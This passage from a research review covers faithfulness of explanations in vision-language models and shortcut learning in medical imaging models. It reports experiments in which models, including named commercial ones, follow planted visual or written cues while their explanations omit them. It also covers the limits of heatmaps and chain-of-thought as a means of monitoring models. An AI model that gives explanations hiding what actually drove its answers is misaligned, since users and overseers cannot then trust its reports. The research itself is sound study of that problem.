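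On natural-scene questions where a model had given the right answer a probability above 99%, it still recovered only 47.5% of the time on average, so the models' own uncertainty does not explain the failures. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the image with a written description of the same scene, recovery rose from 50% to 86%, which means the models were much better at checking a statement against text than against a picture. In the two models whose attention they examined, it was still concentrated on the object in question when the model accepted the false claim about it, so these models had not stopped processing the relevant part of the picture.

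These experiments show that a false statement can change a model's answer, but they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. When a model writes a false statement on its own, something in the image or the question has usually prompted it, and the same thing may affect the answer directly. The effect of a planted sentence also depends on where it is placed. Moving it from the model's reasoning to the user's prompt raised recovery from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL-A3B but lowered it from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B.

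### Cues that the explanation leaves out

Researchers test whether an explanation omits something that influenced the answer by planting a cue, confirming that it changes the answer and then checking whether the text mentions it, because comparing the explanation with the picture can't reveal such omissions. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) did this in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* with 100 questions about which of two marked objects was closer to the camera. They made two versions of each question, one with a cue favouring the right answer and one with a cue favouring the wrong one. The cue might be a written hint, an asterisk next to an option, or a thicker box around one of the objects. They analysed the pairs where the model answered the first version correctly and the second incorrectly, because the cue had probably decided the answer in those pairs.

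Explanations from models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned the cue much more often than those from other models, which almost never did. But even these explanations mentioned cues in the image less often than cues in the text, and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of the box. They were also less likely to mention a cue when it favoured the right answer. Omissions are therefore most likely when the answer is correct and nobody has a reason to look for them.

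Balasubramanian and colleagues then tested two cues that were already present in the datasets. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, every model sometimes acknowledged using the background. On photographs of celebrities, where blond hair is more common among the women, no model acknowledged using gender to judge hair colour, although many mentioned the person's gender. The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to report a cue that seems a reasonable basis for the answer, but they say they have no theory to explain the difference.

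In some explanations, the model reasoned correctly towards the right answer and then abruptly chose the other one. This switch is a warning sign, but it was more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer, so it would help less in detecting correct answers that rest on a cue. It was also less common when the cue was in the image.

A model can mention a misleading cue in its explanation and still follow it. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a written hint to the misleading marks on their polygon pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong option that the cues pointed to in 49 of 50 pictures, up from 44. The number of these errors explained without mentioning any cue fell from 40 to 6. However, 35 of the 49 explanations mentioned only the written hint, so a reader would still not have learned about the marks in the picture.

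Asking the model to disclose more did not reliably help either. Rahimiakbar and colleagues told it to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues before answering. On 40 of the polygon pictures, unreported errors fell from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the endorsed option in 39 of them. On 65 recoloured photographs, the same instruction raised the share of endorsed wrong answers from 83.1% to 95.4%.

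They also ran small tests on recent commercial models, using marks and a written hint together. In questions about artistic style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them in 19 of 21 cases and left them out of 4 explanations. In questions about polygons, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned them every time. With recoloured photographs, GPT-6 Luna followed them in none of 48 cases. The samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that cues still influence current models without being reported, and that the effect depends heavily on the task.

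### Poor reports of sound decisions

A defender of these models could accept all of these findings and still argue that a flawed explanation does not mean the decision was flawed. People also explain good judgements poorly. A radiologist might recognise a fracture at once and then describe it carelessly, but the diagnosis would be just as reliable.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. Lyu and colleagues found 2,914 cases in which the model's reasoning had settled on the false answer implied by the planted sentence. In 742 of them, the model still gave the correct answer, which must have come from something other than the written reasoning, most likely the image. More than half of all recoveries also happened without any mention of the false sentence. The puzzle results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fit the same explanation.

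But a model that gives a correct answer with a false description may also have misread the image and been lucky, or worked out the answer from the text of the question. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4, which received only the text, answered 33 of 51 exam questions with images correctly, compared with 44 for GPT-4V. Some of GPT-4V's correct answers in Jin's study could also have come from the text. Jin and colleagues counted flawed explanations, and their design can't show how many of the 60 decisions behind them were sound.

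To find out whether a model used the right evidence, an experimenter has to change that evidence in the image and see whether the answer changes, as in the X-ray swaps and lesion erasures. If it does, the decision used the right evidence, even if the model described it badly.

Testing whether a particular statement affected the model's answer requires a different experiment. The experimenter keeps the image and question the same, changes the statement, and lets the model answer again. This is difficult because reasoning usually gives away the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 recoloured photographs, of which it had answered only 3 correctly when given misleading cues. When they replaced its reasoning with what it had written without the cues, it got 30 right. When they supplied only the answer it had given without the cues, it got 38 right. With the reasoning but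 without the answer, it got 1 right. Most of the apparent benefit of good reasoning could therefore have come from the answer it contained.

Correcting false descriptions has had mixed effects on accuracy. Uppaal and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to flag false statements in a model's reasoning chain, and made the model rewrite them before it continued. On one test, ThinkLite-VL's share of false descriptions fell from 8.4% to 1.7% and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. When a weaker model did the flagging, the share fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%. If false descriptions had been the main cause of the wrong answers, both versions should have raised accuracy.

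Researchers also disagree about what to conclude when an explanation omits a cue. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a written chain of thought can be misleading and is not enough to understand a model without further checks, though they would still use it for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) respond to this line of argument in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text must leave out much of what the model computed. In their experiments on text-only problems, letting the model generate more text made it mention a planted hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

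They also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that a cue has through the written reasoning from the influence it has directly. In outline, the experimenter takes the reasoning that the model wrote with the cue present and gives it to the model with the cue removed:

influence through the text = P(endorsed answer | no cue, reasoning written with the cue) − P(endorsed answer | no cue, reasoning written without the cue)

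Suppose a model chooses the answer a cue endorses 10% of the time without the cue and 70% of the time with it. If it chooses that answer 55% of the time when given only the reasoning written with the cue, then 45 percentage points of the cue's 60-point effect come through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints could influence answers through the reasoning even when it never mentioned the hints.

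This is a good reason not to treat every omission as proof that the reasoning was only for show, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to decide whether to trust an answer. Suppose a mark on an X-ray leads a model to describe a shadow that isn't there, and that description leads it to the diagnosis. The written reasoning did produce the answer, but a doctor who reads it won't learn about the mark.

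## Measuring whether the reasons are right

An accuracy score requires only the model's answers and the correct ones. To score the internal rationale, researchers also have to estimate which evidence the model used and decide which evidence it should have used. The two main methods are to compute a map of the regions that influenced the answer and compare it with a region people marked, or to change part of the input and check whether the answer changes.

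### Comparing a heatmap with a marked region

Many saliency maps use gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if one of its inputs, or one of the numbers inside it, increased slightly. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, uses gradients for the last layer of an image network that still has a spatial layout. By that layer, the network has turned the picture into a stack of coarse grids, 7 by 7 in ResNet-50. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture.

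Grad-CAM first gives each pattern a weight for a chosen label, such as "horse". The weight is the average, over the grid, of how much the label's score would rise if the pattern were slightly stronger. The method then adds up the weighted patterns at each position and sets negative totals to zero:

weightₖ = average over positions of ∂(label score) / ∂Aₖ(position)

heat(position) = max(0, Σₖ weightₖ · Aₖ(position))

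where Aₖ is the grid for pattern *k*. Suppose a horse classifier has one pattern that responds to manes, with a weight of 2, and one that responds to small printed letters, with a weight of 3. Where the mane pattern has a strength of 0.6 and there is no text, the heat is 1.2. Over a source tag, where the letter pattern has a strength of 0.9 and there is no mane, the heat is 2.7. When the software enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, the tag is the brightest spot.

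For VLMs, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, researchers often use the attention weights on the patches as the heatmap, sometimes after multiplying them by gradients.

Scoring a heatmap means comparing it with a mask, the set of pixels that show the relevant evidence. Suppose a photograph of the road junction consists of nine squares, where the traffic light fills three and the brake lights fill one. Map A gives the brake lights a heat of 0.9, the traffic light's squares 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other five squares 0. Map B gives one of the traffic light's squares 0.9, the other two 0, and each of the six squares outside the traffic light 0.2.

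| Measure | Calculation | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing accuracy | Is the hottest square inside the mask? | No | Yes |
| Overlap | Squares in both the mask and the hot area, divided by squares in either (hot = at least half the maximum) | 3/4 = 75% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Average precision | Rank the squares by heat. At each mask square, take the share of squares so far that are in the mask, then average these shares | (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 64% | (1 + 2/8 + 3/9)/3 = 53% |
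| Share of heat | Heat inside the mask, divided by all heat | 2.1/3.0 = 70% | 0.9/2.1 = 43% |

Map B passes on pointing accuracy, which depends only on the map's peak, but Map A does better on every other measure. A result can therefore depend on the choice of measure. It also depends on the size of the mask, because a random heatmap scores well when the relevant object fills most of the picture.

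### Changing the input

An experimenter can also hide the traffic light behind a grey box, or replace it with one showing green, and see whether the answer changes. This tests influence directly, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that it can miss evidence when either of two cues is enough. Suppose a model answers "red" whenever it detects a lit red lamp or brake lights. When an image contains both, hiding either one leaves the answer unchanged, although the model uses both. The experimenter has to hide both at once to see an effect.

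Researchers who can access a model's internals can block the connections that carry information from the image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that blocking a connection measures how much worse the model gets without it, but not whether the model normally uses it. The paper therefore also replaces the internal values for one input with those from another, which keeps the connection working but changes what it carries.

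Hiding whatever a heatmap highlights combines the two approaches. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 points for PaliGemma, two open VLMs. But the concentration of attention was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues asked each medical question with the real image, a blank grey image, the real image with its patches shuffled, no image, and a similar-looking image with a different correct answer. They used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two versions of it trained on medical questions by reinforcement learning, and their own version, CORAL, which they had trained with a reward for changing its answer when the image changed.

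| Model | Accuracy, real image | Accuracy, shuffled | Accuracy, no image | Same answer after shuffling | Wrong with real image, right with shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 51.8% | 14.0% |
| Trained on text only | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 16.5% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% | 13.3% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 69.8% | 6.0% |

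Reinforcement learning on medical images raised accuracy by 2.3 points, which could be chance, but raised accuracy without any image by 20.3 points. The resulting model has a mirage score of 93%. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes an earlier version of the test and gives an example from the model trained only on text. The experimenters asked whether the liver was normal but replaced the abdominal scan with a chest X-ray. The model wrote in its reasoning that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for judging the liver, then described the liver as normal.

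The main measure is the visual reliance score, which is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the shuffled one. CORAL scored highest, at 16.5 points compared with 12.8 for the original model, though the difference is not statistically significant. Yet CORAL kept the same answer most often after shuffling, which Zafar and colleagues acknowledge is unfavourable.

The last column shows what they call the visual hallucination rate. They argue that a model that relies on the image is unlikely to produce this pattern by chance. But a model that guessed at random on yes/no questions would produce it 25% of the time, and one that ignored the image and always gave the same answer to a question would score a perfect 0%. Part of CORAL's improvement therefore comes from changing its answers less often, but the rate also fell as a share of changed answers, from 29% to 20%.

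Another of their measures, the visual benefit rate, is supposed to be the share of questions that a model gets right with the image and wrong without it. For all four models, the published rate exactly equals the model's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. The two would match only if no model ever got a question right without the image and wrong with it, so the published figures are probably net differences.

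In a larger run on ten benchmarks, replacing the image with a similar one lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical questions and by 48–61 points on general ones. This probably exaggerates the difference. The software chose the most similar image whose label differed from the original answer, but according to the published description, that label could belong to a different question. For example, if the question is whether the liver is normal and the original answer is "yes", the replacement could be an image labelled "no" because it shows no fracture. That image may also show a normal liver, so "yes" would still be correct. Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping X-rays that had opposite labels for the same finding.

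### Counting answers and evidence together

Once researchers have judged the evidence behind each prediction, they can count the four combinations of right and wrong answers and evidence. Suppose a model labels 100 pictures:

| | Right evidence | Wrong evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| **Wrong answer** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Its accuracy is 80%, but it is doubly right on only 60% of the pictures. Two other measures use the same counts:

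prediction trustworthiness = doubly right / all correct answers = 60/80 = 75%

inference reliability = doubly right / all pictures with right evidence = 60/65 = 92%

Someone who wants to know whether a correct answer rests on the right evidence needs the trustworthiness figure. Inference reliability instead measures how often the right evidence leads to the right answer.

Mao and colleagues built their "doubly right" benchmark by asking the language model GPT-3 for visual features that distinguish each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, such as a beak for a bird. They then used Google image search to collect 271,016 pictures that combined a category with one of its features. The vision model being tested had to pick the sentences that best matched each picture. Each sentence named a category and gave a feature as the reason for it.

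With ten categories, the largest CLIP model in their comparison was doubly right on 42.6% of the pictures and chose the right category with a wrong feature on another 44.5%. With 1,000 categories, these figures were 0.7% and 50.0%. The 0.7% is partly due to the harder task, which had 5,810 feature descriptions instead of 63. A picture found by searching for a bird's beak also shows feathers, so a model could correctly choose feathers and still get no credit. Mao and colleagues reduced this problem by accepting the expected feature among the model's top few choices.

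The "why prompt" is a small addition to CLIP, trained on pictures matched with features. It raised the share of doubly right answers, where both the label and the reasons are correct, to 70.8% with ten categories. On a set of scenes, it raised that share from 0.9% to 6.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 25.2% to 15.0%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the other two measures in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Towards Vision-Language Model's Prediction Rationality*. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. They tested two versions of CLIP and two similar VLMs, ALBEF and BLIP, on four sets of pictures. They counted the evidence as right if at least half of the heat in an attention-based heatmap fell on the object. They preferred this to measuring overlap because a bird's head can be enough to identify the bird. In their example, a heatmap of a bird's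 whole body had an overlap of 65.5% and one of its head had an overlap of 36.2%, but the shares of heat on the bird were similar (53.1% and 56.8%).

| Average over four models and four datasets | Accuracy | Prediction trustworthiness | Inference reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.7% | 71.3% | 56.7% |
| Training only a new final layer | 72.5% | 64.8% | 75.7% |
| Fine-tuning with CLIP's matching objective | 81.0% | 68.0% | 81.7% |
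| Standard fine-tuning | 81.6% | 67.0% | 83.5% |

Fine-tuning made the models more accurate, but more of their correct predictions were based on wrong evidence. Trustworthiness fell in 40 of the 48 comparisons, including all 12 on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned shortcuts from the new data.

In some cases, the published percentages also fit a milder explanation, that the evidence was about as good after fine-tuning as before, but the model gave the correct label more often when its evidence was poor. For one version of CLIP on ImageNet, the percentages imply that correct predictions with wrong evidence rose from 8.2 to 13.8 per 100 pictures after standard fine-tuning, while doubly right predictions rose from 55.1 to 67.4. The share of all pictures with right evidence barely changed, from 83% to 81%. For ALBEF on Caltech-101, a smaller set of object pictures,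 the evidence did get much worse, with that share falling from 77% to 50%.

The levels depend heavily on how Wang and colleagues measured the evidence. With a different heatmap method, the trustworthiness of one CLIP model before fine-tuning was 74.8% instead of 89.4%, although its predictions were the same. Fine-tuning lowered trustworthiness with both methods. On ImageNet, the marked region was a rectangle around the object, and when it fills most of the picture, even a random heatmap passes the 50% threshold. The heatmaps always explained the score for the correct label, even when the model chose another, so they did not show what led to its wrong answers. This makes inference reliability harder to interpret.

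### VIGOR

A single mask around the main object is too crude for evaluating a VLM, which may describe colours, materials and actions in the same sentence. Chen and colleagues built VIGOR to test whether models focus on the right part of the image for each of these. It has 1,000 images and 3,011 concepts at four levels: primitive (such as colours and edges), intermediate (textures, materials and shapes), objects and their parts, and scene (actions and spatial relations). They started with 21,352 candidate concepts and kept those that at least two of three language models rated as visible, simple and specific enough.

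The images have 31,433 masks, of which 18,038 came from existing datasets. For the other 13,395, proposed regions came from several sources, including tools that outline whatever a phrase describes and heatmaps from other VLMs. Three small VLMs then either chose the best proposal or rejected them all, and Chen and colleagues kept a mask only if at least two had chosen it. All three made the same decision only 18.3% of the time. Three people checked 500 of the results. On average, they agreed with 82.6%, disagreed with 12.7% and were neutral on the rest.

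To compare models on the same concepts, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write one caption per image that mentioned every annotated concept. Each model processed the image with this caption. For a concept such as "mirror", the researchers took the attention from that word to each part of the image and averaged it over all the model's layers and attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own attention weights). They then compared the resulting heatmap with the mask.

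They tested 26 open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters. InternVL3.5-14B had the best average precision, 31.2%, and InternVL3.5-38B had the best pointing accuracy, 38.7%. Random heatmaps scored 5.8% and 5.7%, respectively. The models' attention was far better than random, but even the best model's attention peaked outside the mask more than 60% of the time.

Size made little difference above about 2 billion parameters:

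| Model family | Average precision (billions of parameters in brackets) |
|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 15.0% (1), 28.8% (2), 29.7% (4), 30.6% (8), 31.2% (14), 30.0% (38) |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.2% (2), 28.3% (4), 26.3% (8), 28.8% (32) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27.5% (3), 28.4% (7), 27.1% (32) |
| Gemma 3 | 26.1% (4), 27.8% (12), 26.6% (27) |

The strongest commercial models are missing because outsiders cannot read their attention weights. Extra training to point out objects in images barely helped, adding at most 0.2 points of average precision in three cases.

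InternVL3.5-14B scored 39.2% on primitive concepts, 36.9% on objects, 34.2% on scenes and 17.7% on intermediate concepts. Scene masks are large, so a high score is easier to get by chance on scenes than on objects. Random heatmaps scored 17.7% on scenes and 5.0% on objects.

Because the captions are fixed, the main test measures attention for words the model did not choose. When eight of the models wrote their own captions, average precision rose from 27.9% to 38.8%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to models mentioning what they can easily recognise. The ranking of the models stayed much the same. Models that wrote better captions, judged by similarity to human ones, did not clearly have better-placed attention (correlation 0.18), but eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. Across 16 models, VIGOR scores correlated at 0.70 with resistance to false descriptions on other benchmarks.

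### Testing the heatmaps

All of the location scores assume that the heatmap shows what the model used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputing the heatmaps. If a heatmap shows what the network learned, it should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmaps as before, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM.

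In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about what a real digit or garment looks like, yet some methods produced heatmaps that traced the shape of the object. A simple edge detector, which outlines shapes without access to the model, produced pictures much like those from the methods that failed. A heatmap of a bird can therefore look convincing just because it shows the bird's outline. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that methods that failed these tests had done well on other measures of quality.

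A heatmap can pass both tests and still highlight the wrong region. Checking the location requires a network whose evidence is already known. To make such networks, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of similar bird species and gave each photograph one of two labels by coin flip, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict the label. They then altered every photograph that had one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colour. A network that scores above 95% on new photographs prepared the same way must be relying on the alteration, so nearly all the heat should fall in the altered region.

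About 70 of their 100 networks reached that accuracy. None of the five heatmap methods, which included Grad-CAM, consistently put nearly all the heat in the right place. SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by removing regions in many combinations, did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP put 69% of the heat there on average. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that the network had relied on its absence. Most methods' heatmaps also did not consistently improve as the alteration became more visible.

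In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object that a network trained on planted features may ignore some of them or also use other features. The coin-flip labels largely address this objection, because only the altered region predicts the label, and a network that uses just one letter of a watermark is still using that region. Zhang and colleagues instead set the network's weights by hand, which removes the doubt about which features it uses but limits the test to networks simple enough to design this way.

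Unlike Zhou and colleagues, a developer checking a new model usually does not know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every X-ray of a child before puberty. The tag stood out in heatmaps for X-rays that had it. But a tester who does not suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without it, and those heatmaps did not reveal the problem. When the planted signal was a blurred background, the heatmaps were unreliable even for testers who knew about it.

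The heatmaps also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag on an X-ray when the network did not rely on it. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the network relies on it until the tester removes the tag and checks whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tags on horse pictures.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with heatmaps, whether or not participants had been warned about such signals, though the difference was not statistically significant among those who had been warned. The median was 2 only among warned participants who used another method,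 which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept that the tester names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may help detect spurious correlations that the tester does not know about.

### What a low VIGOR score can mean

A low score on VIGOR has several possible explanations. The model may have associated a word with the wrong part of the image, but some of the other explanations would not mean that its reasons were wrong.

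The mask may be wrong, as human checkers thought it was in about one case in eight. Or the model may need only part of the region. Average precision is higher when a heatmap covers the whole mask, but a model can recognise a dog from its head. For scene concepts, the hottest areas covered less than 5% of the mask. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model relying on a few cues instead of the whole scene, but a few cues may be enough to tell that someone is sitting.

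Averaging may also hide attention that is in the right place. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a handful of attention heads carried nearly all the causal effect in the models it examined. If a few heads focus on the mirror and hundreds of others do something else, the average will be diffuse. VIGOR's results also suggest this, since average precision was highest in the middle-to-late layers and fell sharply near the end.

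Information from the image can also reach a word indirectly. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traced how VLMs decide whether something is safe. Blocking the final token's attention to the image in every layer preserved at least 92% of the difference in verdict between paired images, while blocking attention to the image from the text after it preserved only 24–56%. Most of the image's effect on the verdict therefore came through that text, so a heatmap of the final token's attention would have missed it.

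A patch's location may not match the information it carries, because the image encoder mixes information between patches. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) added noise to an image, restored the internal values of one patch at a time, and measured how much of the original output returned. The correlation between a patch's effect on the output and its overlap with the object was only 0.06 in CLIP and between −0.02 and 0.09 in six larger VLMs.

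However, their measure of overlap makes this result hard to interpret. They divide the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area the two cover, so a patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One influential patch they cite as having little overlap scored 0.049, so it could have been entirely inside the box. Other influential patches had no overlap, which is better evidence that a patch outside the object can matter.

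The choice of heatmap also affects the ranking of models. With attention, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a higher average precision than its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B (28.4% against 22.0%). With Grad-CAM, it had a lower one (11.8% against 19.1%). Chen and colleagues chose attention as their main method because it matched the masks best. This choice favours the models, but it does not make attention the most faithful method because, as Zhou and colleagues argue, agreement with human judgement shows only that an explanation is plausible.

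Chen and colleagues accept that attention is not a complete causal explanation and that a model may attend to a region without using it, so a high score can also be misleading. The masks would still be useful with a better method of finding a model's evidence. An experimenter could also use them to decide what to edit in an image. They could remove the mirror, for example, and check whether the model still mentions it.

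## Correct diagnoses from the wrong evidence in medical imaging

A medical image shows more than the patient's disease. Staff choose where to scan a patient, on which machine and in what position, partly according to how ill the patient is. For example, they use portable scanners for people too unstable to travel to the radiology department. If treatment began before the scan, tubes and drains may appear in the image. Hospitals also differ in the patients they see and in the markers they place in images to show left and right. All of these can correlate with the diagnosis, and a model trained to minimise its average error can use any of them. Most known cases come from research models tested on stored images, not from products in clinical use.

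Many of these studies report the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia models that recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, marking pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. The model had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

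A rule that ignores the patient and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one does nearly as well as the model did at home. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. For a rule with only two scores, the AUC is the average of these shares:

AUC of the hospital rule ≈ (0.91 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for their model on their test set. When they tested it on each hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

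They then trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when they divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

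Even if the hospital can be recognised from an image, the pneumonia model may not have recognised it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall pneumonia rate. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
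|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but it did no better in Indiana. It is less certain whether the model got worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The original model, trained on both hospitals, did better in Indiana than models trained on either one alone (0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725), though this difference could be due to chance. So the drop from 0.931 at the training hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana mostly means that the 0.931 was inflated.

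The problem can also arise when a model is trained and used in a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's system stored one department's images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

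### Chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a research model trained on the NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a drain.

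The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so the model performed worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

The two groups of X-rays may differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the drain's influence exactly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note, for example, that the labels were more reliable for X-rays with drains. Erasing the drain from an image and checking whether the score falls would be a more direct test. Testing the model in another hospital might reveal nothing, because doctors there use drains too. Zech and colleagues warn that a model which exploits common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little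 clinical use.

Software can sometimes find such a subgroup without a radiologist. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax X-rays by the model's internal values and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. The same method did not separate the important subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

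*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial product, Annalise CXR, on 2,557 stored chest X-ray studies. The model showed no sign of relying on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax. Its AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and its performance on patients without drains stayed within the 0.05 margin that the researchers had set in advance. They suggest that the training labels helped the model distinguish a drain from a pneumothorax, because the labels covered 124 findings, including drains. Performance dropped most for patients who were not upright, the only one of the four subgroups that the labels did not cover. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down, which could also explain the drop.

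This result is encouraging but limited. The lead author was affiliated with the company that makes the product, the test X-rays came from the same population as the training data, and only 65 of the ordinary pneumothoraces were in patients without a drain.

### COVID-19 models and their two sources of X-rays

In 2020, many teams reported models that accurately detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took the X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and the comparison X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published papers used comparison X-rays from a collection of children aged one to five. A model could do well on such data by distinguishing adults from children.

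DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the usual approach by combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, with the NIH collection. Their models did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish data also did much worse elsewhere, even though both the positive and the negative X-rays came from the same region.

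The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on the new data. Some patients who test positive for COVID-19 have no visible signs on an X-ray, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs.

To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps, which highlighted the lungs but also the left/right markers, arrows added for publication and the edges of the image. They also trained a network to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 look like those of patients with it, and vice versa. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it often changed the markers and borders too.

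Finally, the researchers edited the X-rays. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image moved the COVID-19 scores in the expected direction, and had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top border, which imitated a difference in patient positioning between the two sources, also raised the score. The edits are the best evidence of the three because they show that the models' predictions depended on these features.

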